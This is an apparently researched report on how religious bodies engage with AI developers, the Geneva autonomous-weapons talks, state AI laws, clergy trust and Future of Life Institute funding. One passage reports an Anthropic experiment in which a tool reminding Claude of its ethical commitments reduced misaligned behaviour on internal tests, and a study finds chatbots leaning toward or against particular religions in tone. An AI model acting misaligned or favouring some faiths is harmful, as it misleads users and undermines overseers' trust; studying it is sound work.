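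The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* also listed Paris, Bengaluru and Singapore. Paris hosted the second roundtable, and Nairobi hosted the third on 13 October. The fourth was due in Singapore on 4 December, according to *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That report lists only New York, Paris and Kenya as earlier hosts, so the Beijing meeting does not seem to have happened. Abu Dhabi is supposed to host the final summit.

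A meeting in Beijing would have been valuable because religious initiatives on AI, including the Rome Call, have few links with Chinese developers.

The All Africa Conference of Churches, the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya and Muslim leaders met academics and technology specialists in Nairobi. They discussed protecting children, preventing extremists from exploiting AI, and the place of African languages in digital systems, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026). The alliance's chief executive, Al Marzouqi, wrote in *Why faith leaders must be at the table shaping African values* that young Africans now ask AI questions they once took to parents, pastors and imams. Clergy therefore have their own stake in how chatbots answer.

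The covenant is still a plan, and it would be voluntary. The organisers intend a steering group to monitor some of the results, which would go further than the Rome Call does. Monitoring cannot start until they publish a text and companies sign it.

### What did religious advisers contribute to Claude's constitution?

Anthropic uses a 29,000-word "constitution" to shape Claude's values and behaviour. The Associated Press reported that the company wrote it with the help of "a host of religious and ethics leaders", but the constitution's acknowledgements suggest a smaller religious role. Anthropic names 17 outsiders who commented on the document or discussed it in detail. Three, all Catholic, are known for religious work: Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley; Paul Tighe, a bishop and Vatican official; and Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit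 institution. The others include AI safety researchers, lawyers and philosophers.

The acknowledgements credit the outside contributors with improving the document "immensely", but do not attribute any passage to them. Successive drafts with the advisers' comments would show what they changed. Without those drafts, the acknowledgements show only that the three had access and used it, which does not meet Betsill and Corell's test of influence.

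Some of the constitution resembles religious criticism of the AI race. In it, Anthropic admits that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and Leo wants much the same. But Anthropic was using the constitution before the encyclical came out, and AI safety researchers have made this argument for years. The March summit also came too late to shape the original text. Attendees said its purpose was to help refine the constitution, so any effect would have to appear in later versions.

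### Has any company changed its conduct?

The best candidate for such a change is an experiment Anthropic described in May. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked with its staff about how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

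Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Testing a tool that interrupts Claude with a neutral message would help separate the two. It is also unclear how much religion contributed, because Anthropic presented the session as part of its work with "wisdom traditions" but did not say that any of the scholars were clergy or that their advice was religious. Anthropic described an experiment and did not announce that the tool had become part of Claude.

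Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration responded by blocking government departments and contractors from using the company's technology. The refusal matches what many religious leaders want, but the dispute began before the March summit and the encyclical, so neither can have caused it. Religious bodies had opposed autonomous weapons for years, but so had many secular groups and AI researchers, and nothing public links the company's decision to a religious appeal.

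Churches can also apply pressure as shareholders. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York State, filed a resolution asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board concluded that the sales would not contribute to human rights violations. It won only about 2% of the vote. A milder proposal from another investor, for an independent study of the technology's risks, won more than a quarter. Amazon suspended police use of its system a year later, but it did so during the George Floyd protests, which may have mattered more than the shareholder votes. Outside shareholders have even less power at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control most of the votes.

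### Do chatbots treat religions equally?

Religious institutions can also test AI models themselves. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 models respond to people who are thinking of changing religion. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

The test covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, with one message for every possible move from one group to another. In each message, a lifelong member of one group felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. That made 182 messages per model and 3,640 answers in total. GPT 5.4 then scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging the move) to 7 (strongly encouraging it).

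For each religion, J is the average score when people want to join it and L is the average when they want to leave. The researchers calculated two figures for each model:

- Supportiveness = the average of (J + L − 8) across the 14 groups
- Asymmetry = the average of |J − L| across the 14 groups

Suppose a model scores 5 when people want to join a religion and 3 when they want to leave it. The encouragement and discouragement cancel out, so that religion adds 0 to the supportiveness total, but it adds 2 to the asymmetry total. A model can therefore look neutral about conversion in general while favouring particular religions.

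Every model showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. On average, the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while most others tended to encourage it. No model openly urged anyone to convert. The differences were in tone, such as praising one person's courage and telling another not to rush.

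Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because religions differ in how they receive converts and what they demand of them. A warning that a religion is hard to join might be accurate if that religion rarely accepts newcomers. The scoring also depended on GPT 5.4, which was one of the 20 models tested. As a check, six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4's scores were within one point of their consensus 88% of the time.

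The Latter-day Saint church sends missionaries around the world, so it has an interest in what chatbots tell potential converts. Its representatives have also met with Anthropic and attended the New York roundtable. But the researchers published their data and method, so people with other interests can check the result. Their work also gives companies a specific target, which most religious statements on AI do not. A company could test each new model and report its asymmetry, though it could also lower the figure by making every answer equally bland.

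### Are the companies sincere?

People who attended Anthropic's meetings generally thought so. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post believed the company wanted outside views to make its AI more beneficial, and one said senior staff were visibly affected by the discussions. DZ Kalman, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, left a San Francisco gathering hoping that Silicon Valley would stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive", according to the center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026). A participant's article for Religion News Service, *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, was similarly positive.

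Their testimony is useful but limited, because Anthropic chose whom to invite and people may think well of a company that asks for their advice. Even if a company is sincere, consultation is not guaranteed to change what it does. Green, who rejects the charge of ethics-washing, told Scientific American that the meeting he attended left open "what do we do with this information". Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to look at what companies do and the incentives their business creates than at whether executives mean what they say.

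Others see the companies' outreach as at least partly public relations. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press there was "some aspect of PR" to it, though he also thought some staff were earnest. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the outreach a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that talking about how to make AI good assumes that companies should build it.

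Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which gave it a reason to seek support, and some of the Christians it invited wondered at first whether it was looking for political allies. The meetings were confidential, which makes it less likely that the company held them simply for publicity. But confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the company ignored the advice it received.

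Companies may also be influencing the clergy. According to the New York Times, Anthropic used its meetings to argue that Claude could be conscious. Green recalled that this was not central to the March summit, so the emphasis may have varied between meetings. The company openly says it wants to use the dialogues to share its views on AI's effects and how people should respond to the risks. Religious leaders who depend on one developer for their technical knowledge might adopt its priorities without noticing.

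There is little sign that this persuaded the Pope. The encyclical flatly denies that current AI systems have experiences, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is open to the idea that Claude has some form of consciousness.

### Is a more moral AI enough?

Anthropic's consultations only partly answer Leo's objection that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality. The company has sought advice from many traditions and does not want Claude to follow any single one, but it selects the advisers, sets the confidentiality rules and decides what to adopt. It could give outsiders more influence by publishing the advice it receives and explaining why it accepted or rejected each proposal, as governments often do after a public consultation.

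Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. That would reduce the role of hand-picked advisers, but someone would still have to choose the weights. If every person counted equally, small religions would have almost no effect. An anthropologist warned in the same article that consulting religious experts can also favour some traditions and distort others.

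Some investors reject the idea that religious leaders should restrain AI. In late 2025 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, posted a meme mocking Leo's appeal to AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment". Peter Thiel, another prominent investor, argued in lectures that limiting technological progress would amount to summoning the Antichrist. Green thought the strong backlash against Andreessen's post showed that people in Silicon Valley were unusually open to arguments for slowing down, but he also expected some of them to try to subvert whatever the Vatican said.

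## Have religious institutions changed AI law or diplomacy?

Governments and the UN have listened to religious institutions on AI, but no law or treaty has clearly changed because of them. Their longest effort is against autonomous weapons, which the Holy See has asked to have banned for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting rules on these weapons but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

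The table gives each case the highest grade the evidence supports. "Access" means a religious body had a seat, a meeting or a platform. "Language" means its wording entered an official text, and "rule" means the body changed what a government or conference decided.

| Case | Grade | Others who wanted the same |
|---|---|---|
| Holy See at the Geneva arms talks | Access, possibly language | Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots, about 100 states |
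| Interfaith group against killer robots | Access | The campaign's secular members |
| Pope Francis at the G7 | Access | UN Secretary-General, Red Cross |
| Paolo Benanti on the UN advisory body | Access | The body's other members |
| Encyclical and the Trump administration | Access | AI researchers and voters who favour regulation |
| Letters defending state AI laws | Congress did as they asked, but their influence is unproven | State officials, child-safety groups |
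| Bishops in the House of Lords | Access | AI safety campaigners |
| Nigeria's religious coalition | None shown | Nigeria's technology ministry |

### What has the Holy See asked for in Geneva?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks in the 1990s failed to produce a landmine ban. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so it takes part on the same terms as the United States or Russia. Decisions need the consent of all 128 parties. The Holy See could therefore block a weak agreement, but it would need every other party's consent to get a stronger one adopted.

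The Holy See's diplomats have sought limits on lethal autonomous weapons for years. About five years into international talks, one of them urged the parties to make a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit the weapons, Catholic News Agency reported. At a review conference in December 2021, the Holy See was disappointed by the lack of progress. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) blamed resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. In September 2023, the Holy See asked world leaders at the UN for a binding agreement, and for a moratorium until they reached one, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

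In June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he asked leaders to reconsider autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". Few campaigners get such access, but the leaders' joint statement supported responsible military use of AI instead of a ban. The United States, the G7's largest military power, still opposed binding rules in November 2026.

Two months after the summit, Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, quoted the speech to the government experts drafting a text on autonomous weapons. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations* (Balestrero, 2024) draws on Francis's distinction between a choice and a decision. A machine can make a choice, in that its algorithm selects one option. Making a decision also requires weighing values and duties, which Francis thought only a person could do. Balestrero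 concluded that a weapon cannot be morally responsible for a death, so people need proper control over what it does.

The Holy See (2025) again backed an immediate moratorium in New York that September. It made a similar appeal to the UN's Conference on Disarmament in February, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). Pope Leo himself urged a ban shortly before the November talks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*.

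For those talks, the Holy See submitted a paper that draws on *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See asks governments to halt the weapons while they negotiate a binding treaty that would ban some systems and regulate the rest. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the proposed ban, which would cover weapons that target people and any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

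The second part of that ban is stricter than the existing laws of war, which allow an attack that will probably kill some civilians as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Military powers would find it hard to accept a higher standard for autonomous weapons than for bombs or artillery.

The Holy See mainly argues that telling civilians from combatants and judging whether an attack is proportionate require human virtues. It also warns that the algorithms of opposing armies could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict out of control, a risk that might worry even a general who rejected the main argument.

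### What does the interfaith group do?

Religious organisations also work through Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In 2021 it had 180 member organisations from 68 countries, including Pax Christi International, according to Catholic Review. One of its founders was PAX, a Dutch peace organisation with roots in two church groups, though most of the others were secular.

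The campaign's interfaith group issued a statement in May 2023, which the World Council of Churches published. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The Faith Dimension* lists the statement among religious work on AI. The group gives religious leaders a way to support the campaign, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the lawyers, scientists and human rights groups in the coalition.

### What did governments decide in November 2026?

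The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), governments promised further discussions to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count from midway through the conference. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

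The Holy See got a drafting process, but no moratorium, ban or promise of a treaty. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The conference would probably have made the same decision without religious pressure. A group of government experts had just finished a three-year mandate to work out what an agreement might contain, so the conference had to decide what to do next. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted binding rules, and the ICRC issued its own appeal during the conference (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

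### Did religious actors change any of the wording?

The CCW works by consensus, so religious actors had no vote to swing. The best candidate for a change in wording is the phrase "ethical considerations". In August 2024 Balestrero asked the experts to "retain references to human dignity and ethical considerations". Their later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, required "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. The phrase was still in the draft that governments discussed in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

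But Balestrero asked governments to retain these references, so he was probably defending an idea that was already under discussion. He also praised a conference in Vienna that April for giving ethics a prominent role. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the paragraph too. The Holy See may have helped protect the phrase, but there is no evidence that it introduced the phrase.

The ICRC's influence is easier to trace than the Holy See's. Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that in September 2025 delegations discussed new wording written by the ICRC on the weapons' critical functions, the steps of selecting and attacking a target. Nobody has documented a similar discussion of a text by the Holy See.

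The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, says a group of African states joined the call. She describes contributions from the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, Pakistan and Belgium, but none from a religious body. She works for a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and her report is short, so it inevitably leaves people out.

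Official records are also incomplete. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September 2026, 15 governments responded before lunch, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Holy See was not among them, but others were still waiting to speak. The chair also moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, where a Holy See diplomat could have influenced them without any public record.

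According to the same transcript, the chair of the negotiations had deleted one paragraph because some governments thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Lawyers who specialise in the laws of war, such as the ICRC's, are better placed than religious leaders to settle such disputes.

A change in the American position might look like a result of the encyclical. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In May Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for effective human control over lethal force. In September the experts adopted their report by consensus, and a Turkish statement on the final day confirms that the text still referred to control.

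However, most states had insisted on human control for a decade, and the concession may have been a small one. Turkey said in its statement that these references created no new legal standards and that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding agreement. Other reluctant governments could accept the word "control" on the same understanding.

The Holy See did not win its most distinctive demand, a ban on weapons that target people. Members of Stop Killer Robots complained in 2025 that the draft lacked such a ban, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. The Holy See was still asking for the ban in November 2026, after the experts had finished their work.

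The Holy See may also have missed a chance to work with other delegations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper to the CCW on behalf of 44 states, but the Holy See was not one of them. It may prefer to speak for itself, but a joint paper is one way for a small delegation to get its wording considered.

### Do the UN's wider plans for AI draw on religious proposals?

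The priest Paolo Benanti served on the UN advisory body whose final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The UN later set up both. This is the closest a Catholic priest has come to helping design an institution for governing AI. But Benanti sat as an individual expert, most of the other members came from governments, companies and universities, and the report does not show who proposed each recommendation.

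The new dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, in the same week as the AI for Good Global Summit, which the UN also organises. Pope Leo sent the summit a message through Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state. The passages in The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* offer the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" but contain no specific request to governments, so a diplomat could welcome the message without having to act on it.

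On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This resembles the Holy See's 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation. The earlier proposal could have had some influence, but by 2023 many others were suggesting a world body for AI, including OpenAI's leaders, who proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

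The UN seems to have influenced the Holy See's timetable on autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a binding ban by 2026, and the Holy See later told governments that it "strongly welcomes" the recommendation.

No public evidence connects the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security to a religious text. France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, promising outside testing of AI and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome in October 2025 had also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems. But AI safety researchers had recommended both of the Paris Call's measures for years, and several governments already ran institutes to test AI models.

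### How did governments react to the encyclical?

Members of the Trump administration disagreed about *Magnifica Humanitas*. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said it "sounds very profound", though he had read only parts of it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum more or less dismissed the Pope's warnings as "editorializing", according to The Center Square's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses*.

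Vance said in May 2025 that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, but that he thought the Church was. He has also argued repeatedly that too much regulation could stifle AI development. The two views are compatible, because a politician who treats the Pope as a moral guide rather than a source of policy can praise him without changing the law.

In December 2025, before the encyclical came out, an unnamed State Department official told Transformer that "we are actively talking to the Vatican". This shows that the Vatican had access to Washington, but American officials may have been trying to influence the Pope.

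The European Commission welcomed the encyclical on the day Leo published it, according to *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* in The Next Web. The Commission risked little by doing so, because the European Union had passed its AI Act two years earlier. The article suggests the Vatican might have more influence in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where governments aren't bound by the Act and the Holy See has diplomatic contacts.

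Benjamin Jensen, an American defence analyst, argued in CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* that the Pope had connected the national debate on AI to the question of what it means to be human, which American politicians had failed to do. But Jensen does not name a politician who changed position. He recommends next steps for Washington, such as paying for independent tests of AI and tracing the minerals in computer hardware.

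### Did religious groups help to protect state AI laws?

Religious groups came closest to affecting AI law in the American dispute over federal pre-emption, the use of national law to override state laws. The religious coalition that wrote to Congress in November 2025 opposed a pre-emption measure, and Congress left that measure out of the annual defence bill.

The coalition got what it wanted, but many others also opposed the measure, including child-safety groups and state attorneys general and governors from both parties. The Senate had rejected a similar proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July, four months before the religious leaders wrote their letter. A conservative think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, commissioned a poll in which 57% of voters opposed a bill that could block states from regulating AI. The measure would probably have failed without the letter, though evangelical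 opposition may have made it easier for some Republicans to oppose it too.

The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to shift power over AI regulation from the states to the federal government. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal officials to challenge one in court. Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the Institute for Family Studies, told Transformer that a significant number of executive branch staff, especially religious ones, felt increasingly at odds with the administration's approach. These staff could be useful allies, but they did not stop the order.

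American Catholic bishops wrote to Congress about AI in 2025, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's list. Anyone can write to Congress, so the letter alone does not show that the bishops had access to legislators, let alone influence over them. During the debt relief campaign, an opponent in Congress complained about pressure from churches. A similar complaint about AI, or a legislator crediting the bishops with an amendment, would be much better evidence of influence.

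### What can bishops do in the House of Lords?

The United Kingdom is unusual because some religious leaders there help to make the law. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit by right in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of Parliament, where they can speak, propose amendments and vote.

Church of England bishops have used their seats in the House of Lords to discuss AI. Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, served on a Lords committee on AI that in 2018 recommended a national ethical code with five principles. More recently, the Bishop of Hereford spoke about superintelligence in the Lords, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum. Britain has no general AI law for the bishops to have shaped. If the government introduced one, the bishops could decide the Lords vote only if it were very close, and the elected House of Commons can usually overrule the Lords.

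### Is there more influence in Africa or Asia?

In Nigeria, where most people are Christian or Muslim, religious leaders launched the Nigeria Religious Coalition on AI in 2024. The G20 Interfaith Forum's list links to press coverage of the coalition's call for firm regulation, and to a joint warning by the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, that AI could become a "digital idol". A joint appeal is politically useful there because a government that acts on it cannot easily be accused of favouring one religion.

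There is no evidence so far that the coalition has changed a Nigerian rule. The country's technology ministry published its own draft AI strategy in 2024, the year the coalition launched, so the government was already working on the subject. Nigeria was also one of the 44 states behind the joint CCW paper of November 2025, but crediting the coalition for this would require some sign that it had raised autonomous weapons with Nigerian diplomats.

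Religious leaders in India have had good access to politicians. Chinmay Pandya, who helps lead the Hindu movement Gayatri Parivar, has hosted government ministers at an event on AI, and the G20 Interfaith Forum also mentions a major session at India's national AI summit. At a conference in Haridwar, Om Birla, the speaker of the lower house of Parliament, called for ethical AI rooted in spiritual wisdom. Politicians often adopt their hosts' language, so the same words in a bill or a ministry's guidelines would be stronger evidence of religious influence.

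Malaysia is different because its Islamic affairs department, JAKIM, is part of the federal government. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists a government framework for AI that complies with Islamic law, and links to an announcement of JAKIM's work on AI with a local company, Zetrix AI. A religious body with official powers can put its principles into policy without first persuading another institution. But JAKIM's authority covers only Islamic affairs in Malaysia, and the companies that build the most capable AI are elsewhere.

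## How far do religious leaders speak for believers, and how independent are they?

Few believers have any say over who signs statements on AI in their name, so a signature is weak evidence of what believers think. Some signers also hold positions in state bodies, and the Future of Life Institute has funded or helped to organise a good deal of religious work on the subject. These ties don't make an argument wrong, but governments have reason to check how representative and independent a statement is before they treat it as the view of the world's believers.

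### Do the signers represent billions of people?

The organisers of the 2024 Hiroshima meeting claimed that the Rome Call represented most people, because 85% of the world's population identifies with a religion. Aleteia (2024) repeated the percentage, and InDepthNews reported that the religious leaders there "represent billions of faithful around the world". The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* gives a similar figure, 84%.

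These percentages are out of date. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025), in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, estimate for Pew Research Center that 75.8% of people identified with a religion in 2020. Most of the difference comes from a change in how Pew counts people in China. Pew used to count people there as religious if they held certain beliefs or followed certain practices, which put the share with no religion in 2010 at 52%. It now goes by what people answer when asked for their religion, as it does elsewhere, which puts the 2010 share at 87%.

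The Chinese word for religion in the survey question, *zongjiao*, suggests organised religion, so people who make offerings to deities often do not think it applies to them. A count that includes them may describe religious life in China better, but the narrower count suits a claim about whom religious leaders represent, since a person who belongs to no religious body has no leader who could sign for them.

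| Region, 2020 | Christian | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 5.9% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 7.0% | 32.8% |
| Europe | 67.1% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 25.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 84.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.9% | 94.2% | 0.7% | <0.1% | 0.4% |
| North America | 62.9% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 30.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62.0% | 32.8% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 2.6% |
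| World | 28.8% | 25.6% | 14.9% | 4.1% | 24.2% |

Jews (0.2% of the world's population) and followers of smaller religions (2.2%) make up the rest. About 30% of Americans and 90% of people in China have no religion, so religious affiliation is below the world average in the two countries whose policies matter most for advanced AI.

Even an accurate percentage would only show how many people belong to the signers' religions, not how many support the statement. A vote gives a statement a better claim to represent believers. Delegates sent by their congregations passed the 2023 Southern Baptist resolution on AI, so ordinary members had at least an indirect say.

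### Who can speak for a religion?

The Pope is the only religious leader with recognised authority over a worldwide church of more than a billion people, but the world's 1.4 billion or so Catholics are less than a quarter of its religious people. He can settle what the Catholic Church teaches about AI, but he cannot make Catholics agree with it. Most American bishops did not pass on Pope Francis's message about climate change in their columns.

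Sunni Muslims have no single leader whose rulings bind them all. A scholar can issue a fatwa, an opinion on Islamic law, but a Muslim who disagrees can generally follow another scholar. The Grand Imam of Al-Azhar in Cairo is widely respected, but he cannot bind Muslims in Indonesia or Nigeria. Many Shia Muslims follow the rulings of a senior cleric, but they choose among several.

Hinduism has no founder, central office or single creed, and its gurus and heads of monastic orders lead only their own followers. Buddhist monks belong to separate national or regional orders, so even the Dalai Lama has no authority over monks in Thailand. Protestantism also has no central authority.

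Leaders from these traditions can still explain what their scriptures and scholars teach. But a statement with a Hindu signature may have the support of only one Hindu organisation, and a government would need to know which one, how many people belong to it and how it reached its position.

### Do people trust the clergy?

Clergy do not have much public trust. Ipsos' *Global Trustworthiness Index 2024* (2024) surveyed 23,530 people online in 32 countries and found that 29% rated clergy as trustworthy and 38% as untrustworthy. For scientists, the figures were 56% and 15%. About as many people trusted business leaders as clergy (26%), but fewer distrusted them (31%).

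Trust in clergy varies widely by country. In an earlier Ipsos survey of 28 countries, it was highest in Denmark, at 46%, and lowest in Chile, Spain, Argentina and Turkey, according to Christian Today's *Sorry, Rev...we just don't trust you*.

In the United States, 33% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in organised religion in June 2026, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026). Only 20% had as much confidence in large technology companies, and 9% in Congress. Churches therefore have more public trust than the companies they want to influence, but mainly among Republicans, 57% of whom had confidence in organised religion, compared with 17% of Democrats. Trust in individual clergy is no higher. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026) reported that 27% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as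 high or very high in December 2025.

Child abuse scandals caused some of this damage. Americans' confidence in organised religion fell from 60% in June 2001 to 45% in June 2002. In between, The Boston Globe revealed that the Catholic archdiocese of Boston had moved abusive priests from parish to parish. Confidence recovered to 53% by 2004, then declined over the next two decades. The partial recovery suggests that the later decline also had other causes, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* mentions declining religiosity alongside the scandals.

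The share of adults in Britain who trusted priests to tell the truth fell from 85% in 1983 to 65% in a later survey. Christian Today's *Public confidence in clergy hits an all-time low* suggests abuse scandals, falling church attendance and disputes over sexuality as possible causes.

A history of protecting abusers is especially awkward for churches that campaign on AI and children. A technology company could fairly ask why it should take their advice on child safety. A church could answer that it has learned what happens when an organisation investigates itself. That experience is a good argument for independent oversight of AI companies.

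### How independent are they from governments?

Two of the four organisers of the Hiroshima meeting have close ties to governments. One is the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. According to the Holy See Press Office, the forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, also chairs the Emirates Fatwa Council, an official body that issues religious rulings. The Emirati government has ambitious plans for AI, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. The forum would probably find it hard to demand limits on AI that the Emirati government opposed.

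The Chief Rabbinate, whose interreligious commission was another organiser, is part of the Israeli state and has authority over Jewish marriage and divorce there. It cannot speak for all Jews. Hackett and colleagues estimate that 46% of Jews live in Israel and 39% in the United States. Many American Jews belong to Reform or Conservative congregations, whose conversions the Rabbinate does not accept.

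Both bodies helped present the Hiroshima Appeal despite their state ties. The appeal, made while Israel was at war in Gaza, called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, but a religious body could support that call without criticising a particular government.

Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, who heads the Russian Orthodox Church, has also warned about AI. He strongly supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which a council he leads called a "holy war" in 2024. His concern about AI may be sincere, but it would be more convincing as an independent moral judgement if he criticised the Russian army's use of AI, or his government's opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

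In China, the Communist Party recognises five religions and supervises them through official associations. Clergy there could not organise a public campaign against government policy like the one British churches ran over debt. Hackett and colleagues note that some Chinese people may hide their religion from survey researchers because of the state's policies. A statement on AI from an official Chinese religious body would therefore be better evidence of the government's position than of believers' views, which could still make it useful to diplomats.

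The Holy See is not subject to any government, but it has diplomatic interests to protect. Since 2018 it has had an agreement with Beijing on the appointment of bishops, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticising China.

### Who pays for religious work on AI?

The Future of Life Institute has worked with religious groups on several continents. It co-organised a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja, Nigeria, in November 2024, and the Nigerian Tribune also reported the institute's support. It collaborated on the 2025 conference in Haridwar where the speaker of India's lower house called for ethical AI.

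In July 2025 the institute and the All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC) hosted 25 church leaders in Nairobi for two days. The institute's William Jones led sessions. According to the AACC's *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation* (2025), he described AI's benefits for health care and education but warned against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Neither organisation's account of the meeting gives its cost.

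The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, with grants of $30,000 to $300,000 per project. Of the 16 winners it lists, 11 are Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints, two are Muslim, one is Hindu, one is Jewish and one is for both Christians and Muslims. One award, of $174,000, supports a Latter-day Saint initiative called Organized Intelligence, according to the institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026).

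Some of the money will pay for new religious statements. Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa plan a declaration on Islamic principles for AI, and a group in India plans a consensus statement on Hindu perspectives. Both texts will have the same funder, which matters if they are later counted as separate evidence of religious agreement.

The institute required grant applicants to propose "red lines", meaning moral limits that AI must not cross. Applicants could choose their own, but the institute referred them to its position on AI and gave two examples. One was the evangelical letter to President Trump, which Johnnie Moore launched at an event where he and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, spoke on a panel together. The other was an appeal to Pope Leo from a Vatican workshop in which Tegmark took part. Grant holders may not spend the money on lobbying.

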